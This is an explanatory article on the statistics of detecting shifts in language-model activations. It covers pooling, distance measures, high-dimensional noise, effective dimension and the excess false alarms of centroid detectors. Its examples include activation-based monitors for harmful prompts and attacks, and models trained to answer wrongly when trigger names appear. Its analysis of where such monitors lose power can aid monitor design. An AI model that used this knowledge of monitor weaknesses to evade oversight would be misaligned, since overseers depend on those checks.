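# Sample size and dimensionality limits in statistical tests of shifts in neural network activations

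## What does a test for an activation shift compare?

A test for an activation shift compares a neural network's activations under two conditions and checks whether they differ by more than chance would produce. Activations, also called hidden states, are the lists of numbers that the network's layers compute while it processes an input. The test is a two-sample test, which means a statistical test of whether two sets of measurements come from the same population. A language model's activations may shift when a developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a narrower set of data) or when someone sends it a prompt unlike the ones it normally receives.

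Activation shifts are hard to test for because a single activation contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, while an experiment often supplies only a few dozen activations. The result also depends on several choices researchers make before running the test, starting with how they reduce a whole text to one vector.

### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of d numbers for every token. A text of T tokens in a model with L layers therefore produces L × T × d numbers. Most tests need one vector per text, so researchers choose a layer and then either choose one token or pool over tokens.

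The width d is fixed for each model. It is 768 in GPT-2-small and 1,024 in Qwen3-0.6B, the two small models in *Prompt Geometry* (2026), and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. The seven open-weight models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) have widths from 1,600 to 5,376.

Last-token pooling keeps only h_T, the vector at the final token. Mean pooling averages the vectors at all T tokens, (h₁ + … + h_T) / T. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate, so it picks up signals that only a few tokens carry but is more sensitive to outliers. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling worked best for recognising environmental content in text and max pooling worked best for social and governance content, so there is no obvious default.

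*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) compared last-token and mean pooling by checking whether captions of similar-looking images got similar vectors. Averaging over the 128 tokens that the model generated worked better than using any one of them. Averaging over the prompt's tokens only did about as well as using the best single tokens near the prompt's end, probably because the model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so activations at early prompt tokens reflect very little of the text.

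*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) measured how much the choice of pooling rule affects detection. It tested 19 rules on three models by training linear classifiers to recognise 17 concepts, such as academic tone or hedging. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it (0.5 is guessing). Using the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.764, and the best rule gave 0.780. The gap between these two rules was larger on concepts of medium difficulty, from 0.042 to 0.113. Agarwal trained on 700 passages with the concept and 700 without it, though, and the ranking may not hold with 20 of each.

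Researchers also have to choose which layer to test. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took activations at 63 points in Gemma-3-27B (d = 5,376) to find where it best separates descriptions of mood, bodily and suicidal symptoms. Before averaging, they dropped the marker that opens every text because its activations tend to be abnormally large. In a pilot, they also found that excerpts from one questionnaire stood apart from all the others, regardless of clinical content, because they were formatted as bullet points. They therefore had another language model rewrite every excerpt as plain third-person prose. A test on activations can pick up any difference between two sets of texts, including formatting.

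### Three ways to measure distance

Write a and b for two activation vectors. The Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²)

The cosine distance depends only on direction:

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products a_j b_j. Doubling the length of a changes its Euclidean distance to b but leaves the cosine distance as it was.

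The Mahalanobis distance takes into account that activations vary more in some directions than in others. It needs the covariance matrix Σ, a d × d table with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, how each pair of coordinates varies together. Suppose there are just two coordinates, uncorrelated, with variances 9 and 1. Then Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the diagonal, here 10, and measures the total spread. Its eigenvalues are the variances along the matrix's own perpendicular axes, here again 9 and 1. (If the coordinates were correlated, those axes would be tilted and the eigenvalues would no longer match the diagonal.) The formula is

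√((a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b))

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. In the two-coordinate case, a step of length 3 along the noisy first axis has Mahalanobis length 1, and the same step along the quiet second axis has length 3. Both have Euclidean length 3.

Some researchers keep only the diagonal of Σ, which amounts to dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, do this because the clearest anomalies in their experiments appeared in directions where normal inputs barely vary.

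### Three procedures that use centroids

The centroid of m activations x₁, …, x_m is their average, x̄ = (x₁ + … + x_m) / m. Quite different procedures rely on centroids and fail in different ways.

The simplest comparison is the distance ‖x̄ − ȳ‖ between the centroids of the two groups. Researchers often use it to measure drift after fine-tuning. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) introduces a training method that discourages changes in the dominant directions of a model's weight matrices, aiming to preserve general abilities while the model learns mathematics. To check the effect on activations, the researchers ran the same benchmark prompts through the original model and each fine-tuned version, pooled the activations for each prompt, and measured the Euclidean distance between the centroids. The new method's centroids stayed among the closest to the original model's,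 while those of ordinary fine-tuning and two other variants often moved farther. These results rank the distances, but a test would also need to account for how much the distances vary between training runs or sets of prompts.

*Understanding Multilingual Medical ASR Adaptation Through Layer-Wise Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to a speech recogniser, using cosine similarity to compare the mean activations of 100 audio samples before and after fine-tuning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead measures how far each item moved and then averages the distances. It reports an average cosine distance of about 11% after ordinary fine-tuning and near 5% after a gentler method. The two measures can give completely different results. If half the items move one way and half move the opposite way by the same amount, the mean activation stays the same even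 though every item moved.

Anomaly detectors mostly test one item at a time. They measure each new item's distance from the centroid of trusted inputs and flag the item if the distance exceeds a threshold. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for harmful prompts, has one centroid for known safe prompts and one for known unsafe prompts. It computes a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to both and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance is too large. *SALLIE* (2026) uses a baseline detector that scores each input by its cosine distance to an average benign input minus its cosine distance to an average attack. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried Mahalanobis distance on models they had trained to answer wrongly when certain names appear in the prompt.

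The threshold is usually set using the trusted inputs. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed. Feng and colleagues also test their monitors on harmless conversations in Swahili, because unusual inputs aren't necessarily dangerous.

Both of these are distance-to-centroid methods: they judge a shift by how far something lies from a reference centroid. The remaining procedure starts from distances between pairs of items, and asks whether pairs from different groups lie farther apart than pairs from the same group. Its best-known version is PERMANOVA, short for permutational multivariate analysis of variance. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a paper on cell measurements,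 sets out the calculation, which is the same for activations. For two groups of m items:

SS_T = (sum of squared distances over all pairs) / 2m

SS_W = (sum of squared distances over same-group pairs) / m

F = (SS_T − SS_W) / (SS_W / (2m − 2))

With Euclidean distance, SS_T − SS_W equals (m/2)‖x̄ − ȳ‖², so F is the squared distance between the centroids relative to the spread within the groups, even though no centroid appears in these formulas. Zhu and colleagues used the three-group version on 51 excerpts and got their highest value, 6.91, at layer 21. At that value, the symptom groups account for about 22% of the total squared distance, although picking the best of 63 layers biases this figure upward.

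### What a test adds to a distance

A test compares the distance between two samples' centroids with the distances expected by chance if there were no shift. Two finite samples almost never have the same centroid, so a distance above zero is not enough to show a shift.

A test for an activation shift starts from the null hypothesis that there is no shift, for instance that fine-tuning did not change the average activation. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. PERMANOVA estimates it by shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing the F statistic each time. If 3 of 999 shuffles give an F at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.004, where the added 1s count the real labelling as one of the arrangements.

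The false-positive rate is the probability that a test reports a shift when there is none. A test that reports a shift whenever p is at most 0.05 should raise about 5 false alarms in 100 comparisons of identical populations. The actual rate can differ from the target rate. Min and colleagues set their threshold for a rate of 10% and measured averages of 12.5% to 15.7% on four models. Power is the probability that a test reports a shift of a given size when that shift exists. If a test would detect a particular shift in 80 of 100 repetitions of the experiment, its power for that shift is 80%.

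The null hypothesis of "no shift" can mean that two sets of activations have equal means, or that they have the same distribution. The second hypothesis is stronger because it also requires the spread and every other property of the distributions to match. For example, suppose a hidden trigger moves activations two units up along some direction for half of the prompts and two units down for the other half. This changes the distribution a great deal but leaves the mean unchanged.

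Procedures that look as if they are about means can respond to spread. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares the similarity of pairs of normal prompts with that of pairs made up of one normal and one malicious prompt, layer by layer. The approach follows *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which traced the distinction between normal and malicious queries to a small set of middle layers. With squared Euclidean distances the arithmetic is easy. Two normal prompts differ on average by 2 tr Σ_N, where Σ_N is the covariance of the normal group. A normal and a malicious prompt differ on average by tr Σ_N + tr Σ_M + ‖δ‖², where δ is the difference between the true means. The gap is therefore

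‖δ‖² + tr Σ_M − tr Σ_N

and it can be positive with δ = 0, simply because malicious prompts are more varied. Cosine similarity has a similar problem, since prompts that scatter more widely around the same average direction also look less similar to the normal ones. Adding pairs of two malicious prompts would help to separate the explanations.

Zhu and colleagues separately test for unequal spread, and they interpret F as a difference between centroids only at layers where that test finds no significant difference. At layer 21, the p-value for spread was 0.43. This precaution is sensible, but one of their groups has only 8 excerpts, and a test on so few would miss many real differences in spread.

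*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes a monitor that compares a batch of incoming prompts with a batch known to be free of attacks. The broader null hypothesis also suits this use, because a few attacks among many harmless prompts barely move the average.

### The 20-against-20 example

Samples are small for practical reasons. Sometimes people have to write or label the texts by hand. Zhu and colleagues took their 51 excerpts from six clinical instruments, and one psychiatrist assigned each excerpt to a group while another reviewed every assignment. Sometimes the behaviour is rare. Feng and colleagues point out that finding several kinds of failure that are new to existing safety models is a research project in itself, and that developers would probably train those failures out of the next generation. Sometimes each observation requires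 a whole training run. The methods compared in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* took between 156 and 182 GPU-hours each, so a sample of 20 fine-tuned models would take about 3,100 GPU-hours even with the fastest method.

We can compare the tests on a made-up case with known answers. It has two groups of m = 20 activations with d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3-8B. Every coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of the others. The groups' distributions differ only in the true mean of one coordinate, by 2 standard deviations. So Σ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, all its eigenvalues are 1, tr Σ = 4,096 and ‖δ‖ = 2. In real activations, the coordinates are correlated and a few directions carry much of the variance. This makes the effective dimension smaller, since it is roughly the number of directions with substantial variance.

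This shift is large. In the coordinate where it occurs, a cut-off halfway between the two means would put 84% of items in the right group. The difference between two averages of 20 items has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32 in that coordinate, so the shift is more than six standard errors, and a researcher who tested that coordinate alone would detect it almost every time. But researchers usually don't know in advance which coordinate to test, and the other 4,095 contain only noise.

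## Why does the distance between centroids miss shifts in high dimensions?

The distance between two centroids combines the differences in all d coordinates, including those that haven't shifted. Every coordinate adds sampling noise, and over thousands of coordinates this noise makes a real shift hard to detect. In the 20-against-20 example, a test based on the distance detects the shift only about 11% of the time.

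### Where the noise comes from

Consider a single coordinate j with variance σ_j². An average of m items has a sampling error with variance σ_j²/m, so the two groups' averages differ by the true difference δ_j plus an error with variance 2σ_j²/m. The square of this difference averages δ_j² + 2σ_j²/m. Positive and negative errors would cancel in a plain sum, but their squares can't. Adding up all the coordinates gives the expected squared distance between the centroids:

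E‖x̄ − ȳ‖² = ‖δ‖² + (2/m) tr Σ

The first term comes from the shift and the second from noise. In the 20-against-20 example, tr Σ is 4,096, so the noise term is 2 × 4,096 / 20 = 409.6. Without a shift, the centroids would lie about √409.6 ≈ 20.2 apart. The true shift has length 2 and adds 4 to the squared distance, which raises the distance to about 20.3.

Such a small change could still be visible if the distance barely varied from sample to sample. For Gaussian activations with no shift, the standard deviation of the squared distance is

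(2/m) √(2 tr(Σ²))

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue in the example is 1, so this sum is again 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 9. The shift adds 4, less than half of that.

PERMANOVA has the same problem. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the total sum of squares, so with Euclidean distances, F always increases with the distance between the centroids. In the example, the shift raises the average F from about 1.00 to 1.01, while F varies by about 0.02 between samples.

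The noise term also distorts comparisons of raw distances. It is five times larger with 20 items per group than with 100. If the groups have different covariance matrices Σ_X and Σ_Y, the noise term becomes (tr Σ_X + tr Σ_Y) / m, so a fine-tuning method that makes activations more variable will seem to move the centroid farther even if the true mean doesn't change.

### Subtracting the noise term

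The obvious remedy is to estimate the noise term and subtract it. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, proposed the statistic

M = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² − (2/m) tr S

where S is the sample covariance matrix, estimated from how far items lie from their own group's centroid. M averages ‖δ‖², which is 4 in the example and 0 without a shift. They wanted a replacement for Hotelling's T², the classical test for equal means, which breaks down in high dimensions because it needs the inverse of S.

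Chen and Qin (2010), in *A Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Data with Applications to Gene-Set Testing*, took another route. The squared length of the centroid x̄ is the sum of all the products x_i · x_j divided by m². Products of two different items average to the squared length of the true mean. The product of an item with itself is larger, because it also contains the item's own random variation, and these self-products account for the whole noise term. Chen and Qin therefore leave them out:

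T = average of x_i · x_j + average of y_i · y_j − 2 × average of x_i · y_j

where the first two averages run only over pairs of different items.

When the two groups are the same size, T and M are equal. The two tests still differ because they use different estimates of tr(Σ²) to judge whether that number is large. In Chen and Qin's simulations with 500 and 1,000 dimensions, their own estimate was on average between 1% too low and 11% too high, while the older one was 7% to 39% too high. Overestimating tr(Σ²) makes a test too cautious. With 500 weakly dependent coordinates, the new test had a power of about 51% and the old one about 40%. With strongly dependent coordinates, the figures were 32% and 12%. Chen and Qin also drop the assumption that both groups have the same covariance matrix, and they set no direct limit on d relative to m.

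Subtracting the noise term puts the average in the right place, but the random variation around it remains. For two groups of m items with the same covariance matrix, both papers arrive at the same approximate power:

power ≈ Φ(−z + (m/2)‖δ‖² / √(2 tr(Σ²)))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a false-positive rate of 5%. The fraction is the shift's contribution to the squared distance divided by the standard deviation given above. In the example it is 4 / 9.05 ≈ 0.44, so the power is Φ(−1.20), or about 11%. A test that reported a shift at random 5% of the time would have a power of 5%.

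Collecting more data for just one of the two groups helps a little. With an unlimited number of reference activations and 20 new ones, the standard deviation would halve and the power would rise to about 22%.

Pairing can help far more. When the same prompts go through both models, as in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, each prompt gives a difference between two activations. Chen and Qin describe a version of their test for such data that replaces Σ with the covariance matrix of the differences. If every coordinate in the example has a correlation of 0.9 between the two versions of the model, the noise term falls from about 410 to 41 and the power rises above 99%. This works only if fine-tuning preserves most of the variation between prompts. A comparison of normal and suspicious prompts can use pairing only if someone writes them in matched pairs.

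### The √d law

Setting the power to 80% and solving for the sample size gives

m ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2 tr(Σ²)) / ‖δ‖²

where 0.842 is the value with Φ(0.842) = 80%. The example's shift of length 2 needs about 28 items per group at d = 256, 56 at d = 1,024 and 112 at d = 4,096. (The true numbers are slightly higher, because the formula leaves out some variance that the shift itself adds.) If the researcher knew the direction of the shift and measured activations only along it, three items per group would give a power of 79% and four would give 88%, whatever the value of d.

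For a shift of fixed length and independent coordinates of equal variance, the required sample size grows with the square root of the dimension d, so it doubles every time d quadruples. This is the √d law. If the sample size is fixed instead, the smallest shift the test can detect grows more slowly, with the fourth root of d. With 20 items per group and d = 4,096, the test needs a shift of about 4.7 standard deviations to reach 80% power.

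The law depends on how the shift changes as the dimension grows. If ‖δ‖ stays fixed, every added coordinate contains only noise. If every coordinate instead shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, ‖δ‖² grows in proportion to d, while the noise grows only with √d. With 20 items per group, the formula then gives a power of about 30% at d = 256, 73% at d = 1,024 and over 99% at d = 4,096. No single coordinate would be of much use, since its shift is only about a third of its standard error. Chen and Qin make the general point that if all coordinates shift equally, high-dimensional data can reveal smaller differences per coordinate than low-dimensional data can.

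Between these extremes, power rises with d if ‖δ‖² grows faster than √d and falls if it grows more slowly. If some coordinates shift by the same amount and the others do not shift, the number of shifted coordinates has to double each time d quadruples to keep the power constant. Whether shifts are harder to detect in a wider model therefore depends on how many of the extra dimensions shift.

### Effective dimension

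The effective dimension of real activations, also called their participation ratio, has an exact formula:

r = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

If k directions have the same variance and the rest have none, r equals k. The largest possible value of r is d. For the two coordinates with variances 9 and 1 from the previous section, r is 10² / 82 ≈ 1.2, because most of the variation lies along one axis.

The formula for r appears in Bai and Saranadasa's account of a 1958 test by the statistician Arthur Dempster. Dempster treated the squared distance between centroids as if it were the sum of r equally variable squared terms. The fluctuations in these terms average out more as r grows, so the squared distance without a shift has a standard deviation of √(2/r) times the noise term. In the example, r is 4,096, so the standard deviation is 2.2% of 409.6, or about 9, as before.

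If all the variance lies in r equally variable directions, and we measure the shift in standard deviations of those directions, the √d law becomes a √r law. A low effective dimension then makes shifts along high-variance directions easier to detect, but it hides shifts along low-variance ones. Suppose the example's total variance of 4,096 were concentrated in 40 directions, each with a standard deviation of about 10. A shift of two standard deviations along one of them would have a length of about 20, and a test with 20 items per group would detect it more than 90% of the time. The same test would detect a shift of length 2, as in the original example, only about 5.5% of the time, even if the shift lay in a direction with no noise, because the distance combines that direction with the 40 noisy ones.

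### How large is r in language models?

Published values of r range from about 1 to about 1,000, partly because researchers compute it from different vectors.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained several copies of a 12-layer model of width 768 that differed only in their random starting point. In the copies that trained successfully, r fell to roughly 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer.

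*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the middle layers of all eight, almost all the variance lay in a single direction, so r was close to 1. In the last layers, r rose again. One likely reason r was so low is that the study pooled tokens from all positions, including the first, where activations can be enormous. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) give an example from Gemma 2 in which one coordinate reaches 2,048 at the marker that opens the text and no more than 324 at any other token. A few such tokens can dominate the covariance matrix. For a test that uses one vector per text and leaves out the opening marker, r may be much higher.

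In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) used one vector per prompt, taken at the final token, in 18 models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda removed the direction for the model's predicted next token and divided the remaining directions into three groups. On prompts with one-word answers, the ten instruction-tuned models had an r of about 4 in the directions where prompts differed most, about 10 in the next group, and 33 to 65 in the thousands of directions left over. In none of the groups did r grow with model width. In the leftover directions, r was 36 and 42.5 for the two widest models and 48 and 65 for the two narrowest.

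The choice of prompts mattered more than the width. In the first group of directions, r averaged 13.6 on 96 open-ended story openings, compared with 4 on the prompts with one-word answers. This is probably because the one-word-answer prompts were 14 questions in 16 wordings each, so their activations had fewer ways to vary. A researcher planning a test should measure r on texts like those in the test, at the same layer and with the same pooling rule.

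Some indirect evidence about r comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, in which Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B partly undo each other's work. The cosine similarity of two independent random vectors with mean zero has a variance of roughly 1/r. If all 4,096 dimensions of the model's activations varied equally, a cosine similarity of −0.1 between the outputs of two adjacent layers would be a six-sigma event, meaning six standard deviations from zero. The researchers also compared the cosines with those of outputs drawn at random from the model's real activations. By that comparison, a typical case of one layer opposing the previous one, with a cosine of −0.1 or lower, was only about a three-sigma event. Very roughly, this puts r at 900 or less.

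*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports the highest value, about 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers of one design. This value is for activations inside the feed-forward blocks, while most tests use hidden states. The calculation also uses each coordinate's mean square instead of the eigenvalues. This ignores correlations between coordinates, so it gives a larger number than the eigenvalues would.

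In hidden states, r seems to range from a few to perhaps several hundred, far below the width. The example uses 4,096 equal directions to simplify the arithmetic, but this isn't the worst case, as the next calculation shows.

### One very noisy coordinate

Language models often have outlier coordinates, which vary far more than the rest. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across the eight models. The top five together accounted for about 19%.

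Add one such coordinate to the 20-against-20 example. To hold 9% of the total, it needs a variance of about 405, while the other 4,096 coordinates keep a variance of 1. The total variance rises by only a tenth, but tr(Σ²) jumps from 4,096 to about 168,000, because it squares each variance. This cuts r from 4,096 to about 120. The standard deviation of the squared distance rises from 9 to 58, and the shift still adds only 4. Power drops to about 6%, and the sample size for 80% power rises from 112 per group to about 720. (These figures are rough, because the normal approximation behind the formula fails when one direction dominates.)

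If one coordinate holds a share s of the variance, r is at most 1/s², however the other coordinates vary. When that share is 17%, r can't exceed 35.

Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation turns the outlier into one ordinary coordinate among 4,097 and brings the power back to 11%. Removing the outlier coordinate has the same effect in the example. Chen, Li and Zhong (2014), in *Two-Sample Tests for High Dimensional Means with Thresholding and Data Transformation*, include the rescaling in their version of the test so that the result doesn't depend on each coordinate's units.

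Both remedies hurt detection if the shift occurs in the outlier itself. A shift of two of its standard deviations has a length of about 40, and the unscaled test would detect it nearly every time. Rescaling reduces the length to 2 and brings the power back to 11%, while removing the outlier also removes the shift from the data.

This could easily happen in practice, since outlier coordinates often carry content. Roh and colleagues set single coordinates to zero in Qwen-3-8B and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Removing the most important coordinate for each subject lowered the average accuracy from 73% to 22%. The important coordinates mostly had large activations, and some responded to particular subject matter, such as biological terms or mathematical symbols. Rescaling outlier coordinates is therefore safer than removing them. It's worth running the test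 both with and without rescaling, provided the researcher plans this in advance and corrects for making two tests.

However, Roh and colleagues looked for coordinates with a large average size, and only a coordinate's variance adds noise. A coordinate that is always near 1,000 in both groups cancels when we subtract one centroid from the other.

Chakraborty and colleagues also checked whether outliers drove their results by clipping the five most variable coordinates at three standard deviations. Their estimates of r barely changed. This is weak evidence that outliers are harmless, because such clipping removes almost none of the variance of a roughly Gaussian coordinate.

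### Estimating r from a few items

A small sample makes r look small. The sample covariance matrix of m items has at most m − 1 eigenvalues above zero, so the estimate can't exceed m − 1 even if the true r is in the thousands. The reason is that tr(S²) is too large. It averages about tr(Σ²) + (tr Σ)²/m, and putting this into the definition of r gives an estimate of about

rm / (r + m)

With 20 items, a true r of 5 is estimated as about 4, a true r of 50 as about 14, and any true r of 500 or more as 18 or 19. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio is highly biased in small samples. They propose a corrected estimator, and its results on activations from a large language model didn't depend on the number of samples.

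Small samples can be unreliable. When Chakraborty and colleagues ranked their eight models by r, the ranking based on 10 texts had almost no relation to the ranking based on 1,000 (rank correlation 0.05). With 100 texts, the correlation was at least 0.98. Each of their texts supplied many tokens, so 10 texts that supply one vector each would be even less reliable.

The bias is too small to explain Guda's low values. Correcting for the sample of 224 prompts raises the estimates from 33–65 to about 39–91, still far below the thousands of available dimensions. The correction should probably be larger, because the 224 prompts contain only 14 different questions.

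In a test, the same bias inflates the estimated noise. If a researcher used tr(S²) from the 40 activations in the example without correcting it, the estimated standard deviation of the squared distance would be about 94 instead of 9, and the test would almost never report anything. Bai and Saranadasa therefore subtract the excess and estimate tr(Σ²) by

n² / ((n + 2)(n − 1)) × (tr(S²) − (tr S)²/n)

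with n = 2m − 2. Chen and Qin's estimate avoids most of the excess by leaving out self-products again. A permutation test doesn't need the estimate at all, since the shuffled data show directly how much the distance varies.

### Shifts in a few coordinates

The squared distance is inefficient when a shift affects only a few coordinates. As Chen, Li and Zhong explain, every coordinate adds noise, but only the shifted ones add signal. If a researcher knew that the shift was confined to a certain set of k coordinates, they could compute the distance from those alone, and the noise would grow with √k instead of √d.

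Without that knowledge, the researcher can look at the largest coordinate difference. The simplest version divides the difference between the two averages in each coordinate by its standard error, and reports a shift if the largest result passes a threshold. The Bonferroni correction sets this threshold by dividing the 5% false-positive rate by the number of coordinates, which gives about 4.4 standard errors for 4,096 coordinates. The shift in the example is 6.3 standard errors, so this test has a power of about 97%. If the researcher has to estimate each coordinate's standard deviation from the 40 items, the power is still about 88%, compared with 11% for the squared distance.

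High dimensions also affect the largest-coordinate test less, because its threshold rises very slowly as d grows. With known variances, detecting the example's shift requires about 10 items per group at d = 256, 12 at d = 1,024 and 14 at d = 4,096.

The advantage disappears quickly as the shift is spread over more coordinates. The table shows this for a shift of length 2, divided equally among the coordinates it affects, with 20 items per group and d = 4,096.

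| Coordinates that share the shift | Power, largest coordinate | Power, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 11% |
| 4 | 41% | 11% |
| 16 | 9% | 11% |
| 4,096 | 5% | 11% |

The two tests have about equal power at a dozen coordinates. When all coordinates have equal variance, the power of the squared-distance test depends only on the length of the shift, so it is the same in every row.

Chen and Qin's simulations show the same pattern. They used 1,000 coordinates and shifted some of them by about 0.93 standard deviations. When 6 coordinates shifted, the Bonferroni test had a power of 37% with 20 items per group, and their own test had 24%. With 30 items per group, the figures were 84% and 41%. They write that their own test was more powerful in this case, but their table shows this only for 10 items per group, where both tests were near 10%. When 22 coordinates shifted by the same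 amount, their test had a power of 98% with 20 items per group, and the Bonferroni test had 81%.

Chen, Li and Zhong combine the two approaches. Their test measures each coordinate's difference in standard errors, squares it, and adds up only the values above a threshold of up to 2 log d. For d = 4,096, the highest threshold is about 16.6. In the example, noise alone exceeds it in about 0.2 coordinates on average, while the shifted coordinate has a value of around 40. For weaker shifts, they try many thresholds and keep the most extreme result, with a stricter cut-off to allow for the search. Their theory assumes that each coordinate depends only weakly on most of the others, which is doubtful for activations with an effective dimension in the tens.

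All of these tests rely on the shift aligning with a few of the network's own coordinates. A shift along a general direction changes thousands of coordinates slightly, as in the last row of the table. Roh and colleagues linked some coordinates to biology and mathematics, which suggests that a change of subject matter could show up in a few coordinates. There is less reason to expect this for a change in something like honesty or tone.

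## Why do new items fall farther from a centroid than the items that defined it?

A centroid lies closer to the items it averages than to new items from the same distribution, because each averaged item moves the centroid slightly towards itself. If an anomaly detector computes its centroid and threshold from the same few items, it will flag too many new items even when nothing has shifted. In the 20-against-20 example, it flags about 99% of the new items.

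### The size of the gap

Suppose x₁, …, x_m are independent reference items with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and x̄ is their centroid. The centroid's error, x̄ − μ, has covariance Σ/m. A new item x is independent of that error, so the two variances add up:

E‖x − x̄‖² = (1 + 1/m) tr Σ

For a reference item x_i the calculation is different, because x̄ contains x_i with weight 1/m:

x_i − x̄ = (1 − 1/m)(x_i − μ) − (1/m) × (sum of x_j − μ over the other m − 1 items)

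The first part contributes (1 − 1/m)² tr Σ to the expected squared distance, and the second contributes (m − 1)/m² × tr Σ. Together they give

E‖x_i − x̄‖² = (1 − 1/m) tr Σ

The expected squared distance is therefore (2/m) tr Σ larger for a new item than for a reference item. In the example, it is about 4,301 for a new item and 3,891 for a reference item. The distances themselves are about 65.6 and 62.4, a difference of only 5%.

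### Why a small gap looks large

Whether a 5% difference matters depends on how much the distances vary, and in high dimensions they vary little. For Gaussian activations with effective dimension r, the standard deviation of an item's squared distance is √(2/r) times its mean, as it is for the squared distance between centroids. With r = 4,096, this is 2.2% of the mean.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this concentration with 10,000 distances between random Gaussian points. The average distance rises from about 2.3 in 3 dimensions to 24.5 in 300, where no distance is below 20. The standard deviation stays at about 1, so the spread shrinks relative to the average. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found the same decline in relative spread for standardised uniform,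 heavy-tailed and sparse data.

Nielsen and colleagues compared representations from five language models and were surprised to find that distances did not always concentrate. A low effective dimension r would explain this, since the spread depends on r and not on the number of coordinates.

Dividing the relative gap, 2/m, by the relative spread, √(2/r), gives the gap in standard deviations:

gap ≈ √(2r) / m

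In the example, the gap is √8,192 / 20 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations. Keeping it to a tenth of a standard deviation with r = 4,096 would require about 900 reference items.

### How many false alarms follow

A common method is to compute the reference items' distances from their own centroid and flag any new item whose distance from that centroid is more than two standard deviations above the reference mean (z > 2). If the distances are roughly normal, this should flag 2.3% of unshifted items.

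In the example, the reference items' squared distances from the centroid have a mean of 3,891 and a standard deviation of 0.95 × √8,192 ≈ 86, so the threshold is 3,891 + 2 × 86 = 4,063. New items' squared distances have a mean of 4,301 and a standard deviation of 1.05 × √8,192 ≈ 95. The threshold is therefore 2.5 standard deviations below the new items' mean, and the detector flags Φ(2.5) ≈ 99% of new items.

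The same calculation for other cases gives these false-positive rates:

| Effective dimension r | 20 reference items | 100 reference items | 1,000 reference items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 20% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| 4,096 | 99% | 14% | 2.8% |

These are Gaussian calculations that treat the reference mean and standard deviation as equal to their expected values. At r = 50, squared distances are somewhat skewed, so the true rates are up to a percentage point higher. The first two rows are the most realistic, since hidden states seem to have an effective dimension of at most several hundred.

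This error is easy to overlook because it makes a detector look accurate. Suppose a researcher tests the detector from the example on the 20 reference items and the 20 shifted ones. It flags perhaps one reference item and nearly all the shifted items, so its accuracy is above 95%. But the shift adds only 4 to a squared distance of 4,301. The researcher can find the error only by testing the detector on new, unshifted items, which it would flag just as often as the shifted ones.

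The problem is worse when a test compares groups of distances. If a researcher runs a t-test comparing how far 20 reference items and 20 new items are from the reference centroid, the gap in the example is about 14 standard errors. Even at r = 50, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would report a nonexistent shift about a third of the time.

With the Mahalanobis distance, the reference distances can all be equal. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that if n items have at least n − 1 coordinates, every item lies at the same Mahalanobis distance from the centroid, (n − 1)/√n, whatever the data. (The covariance matrix has no inverse in this case, so they measure distances within the subspace that the items span.) For 20 activations, that distance is 4.25. The standard deviation of the reference distances is then zero, so the z-score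 is undefined.

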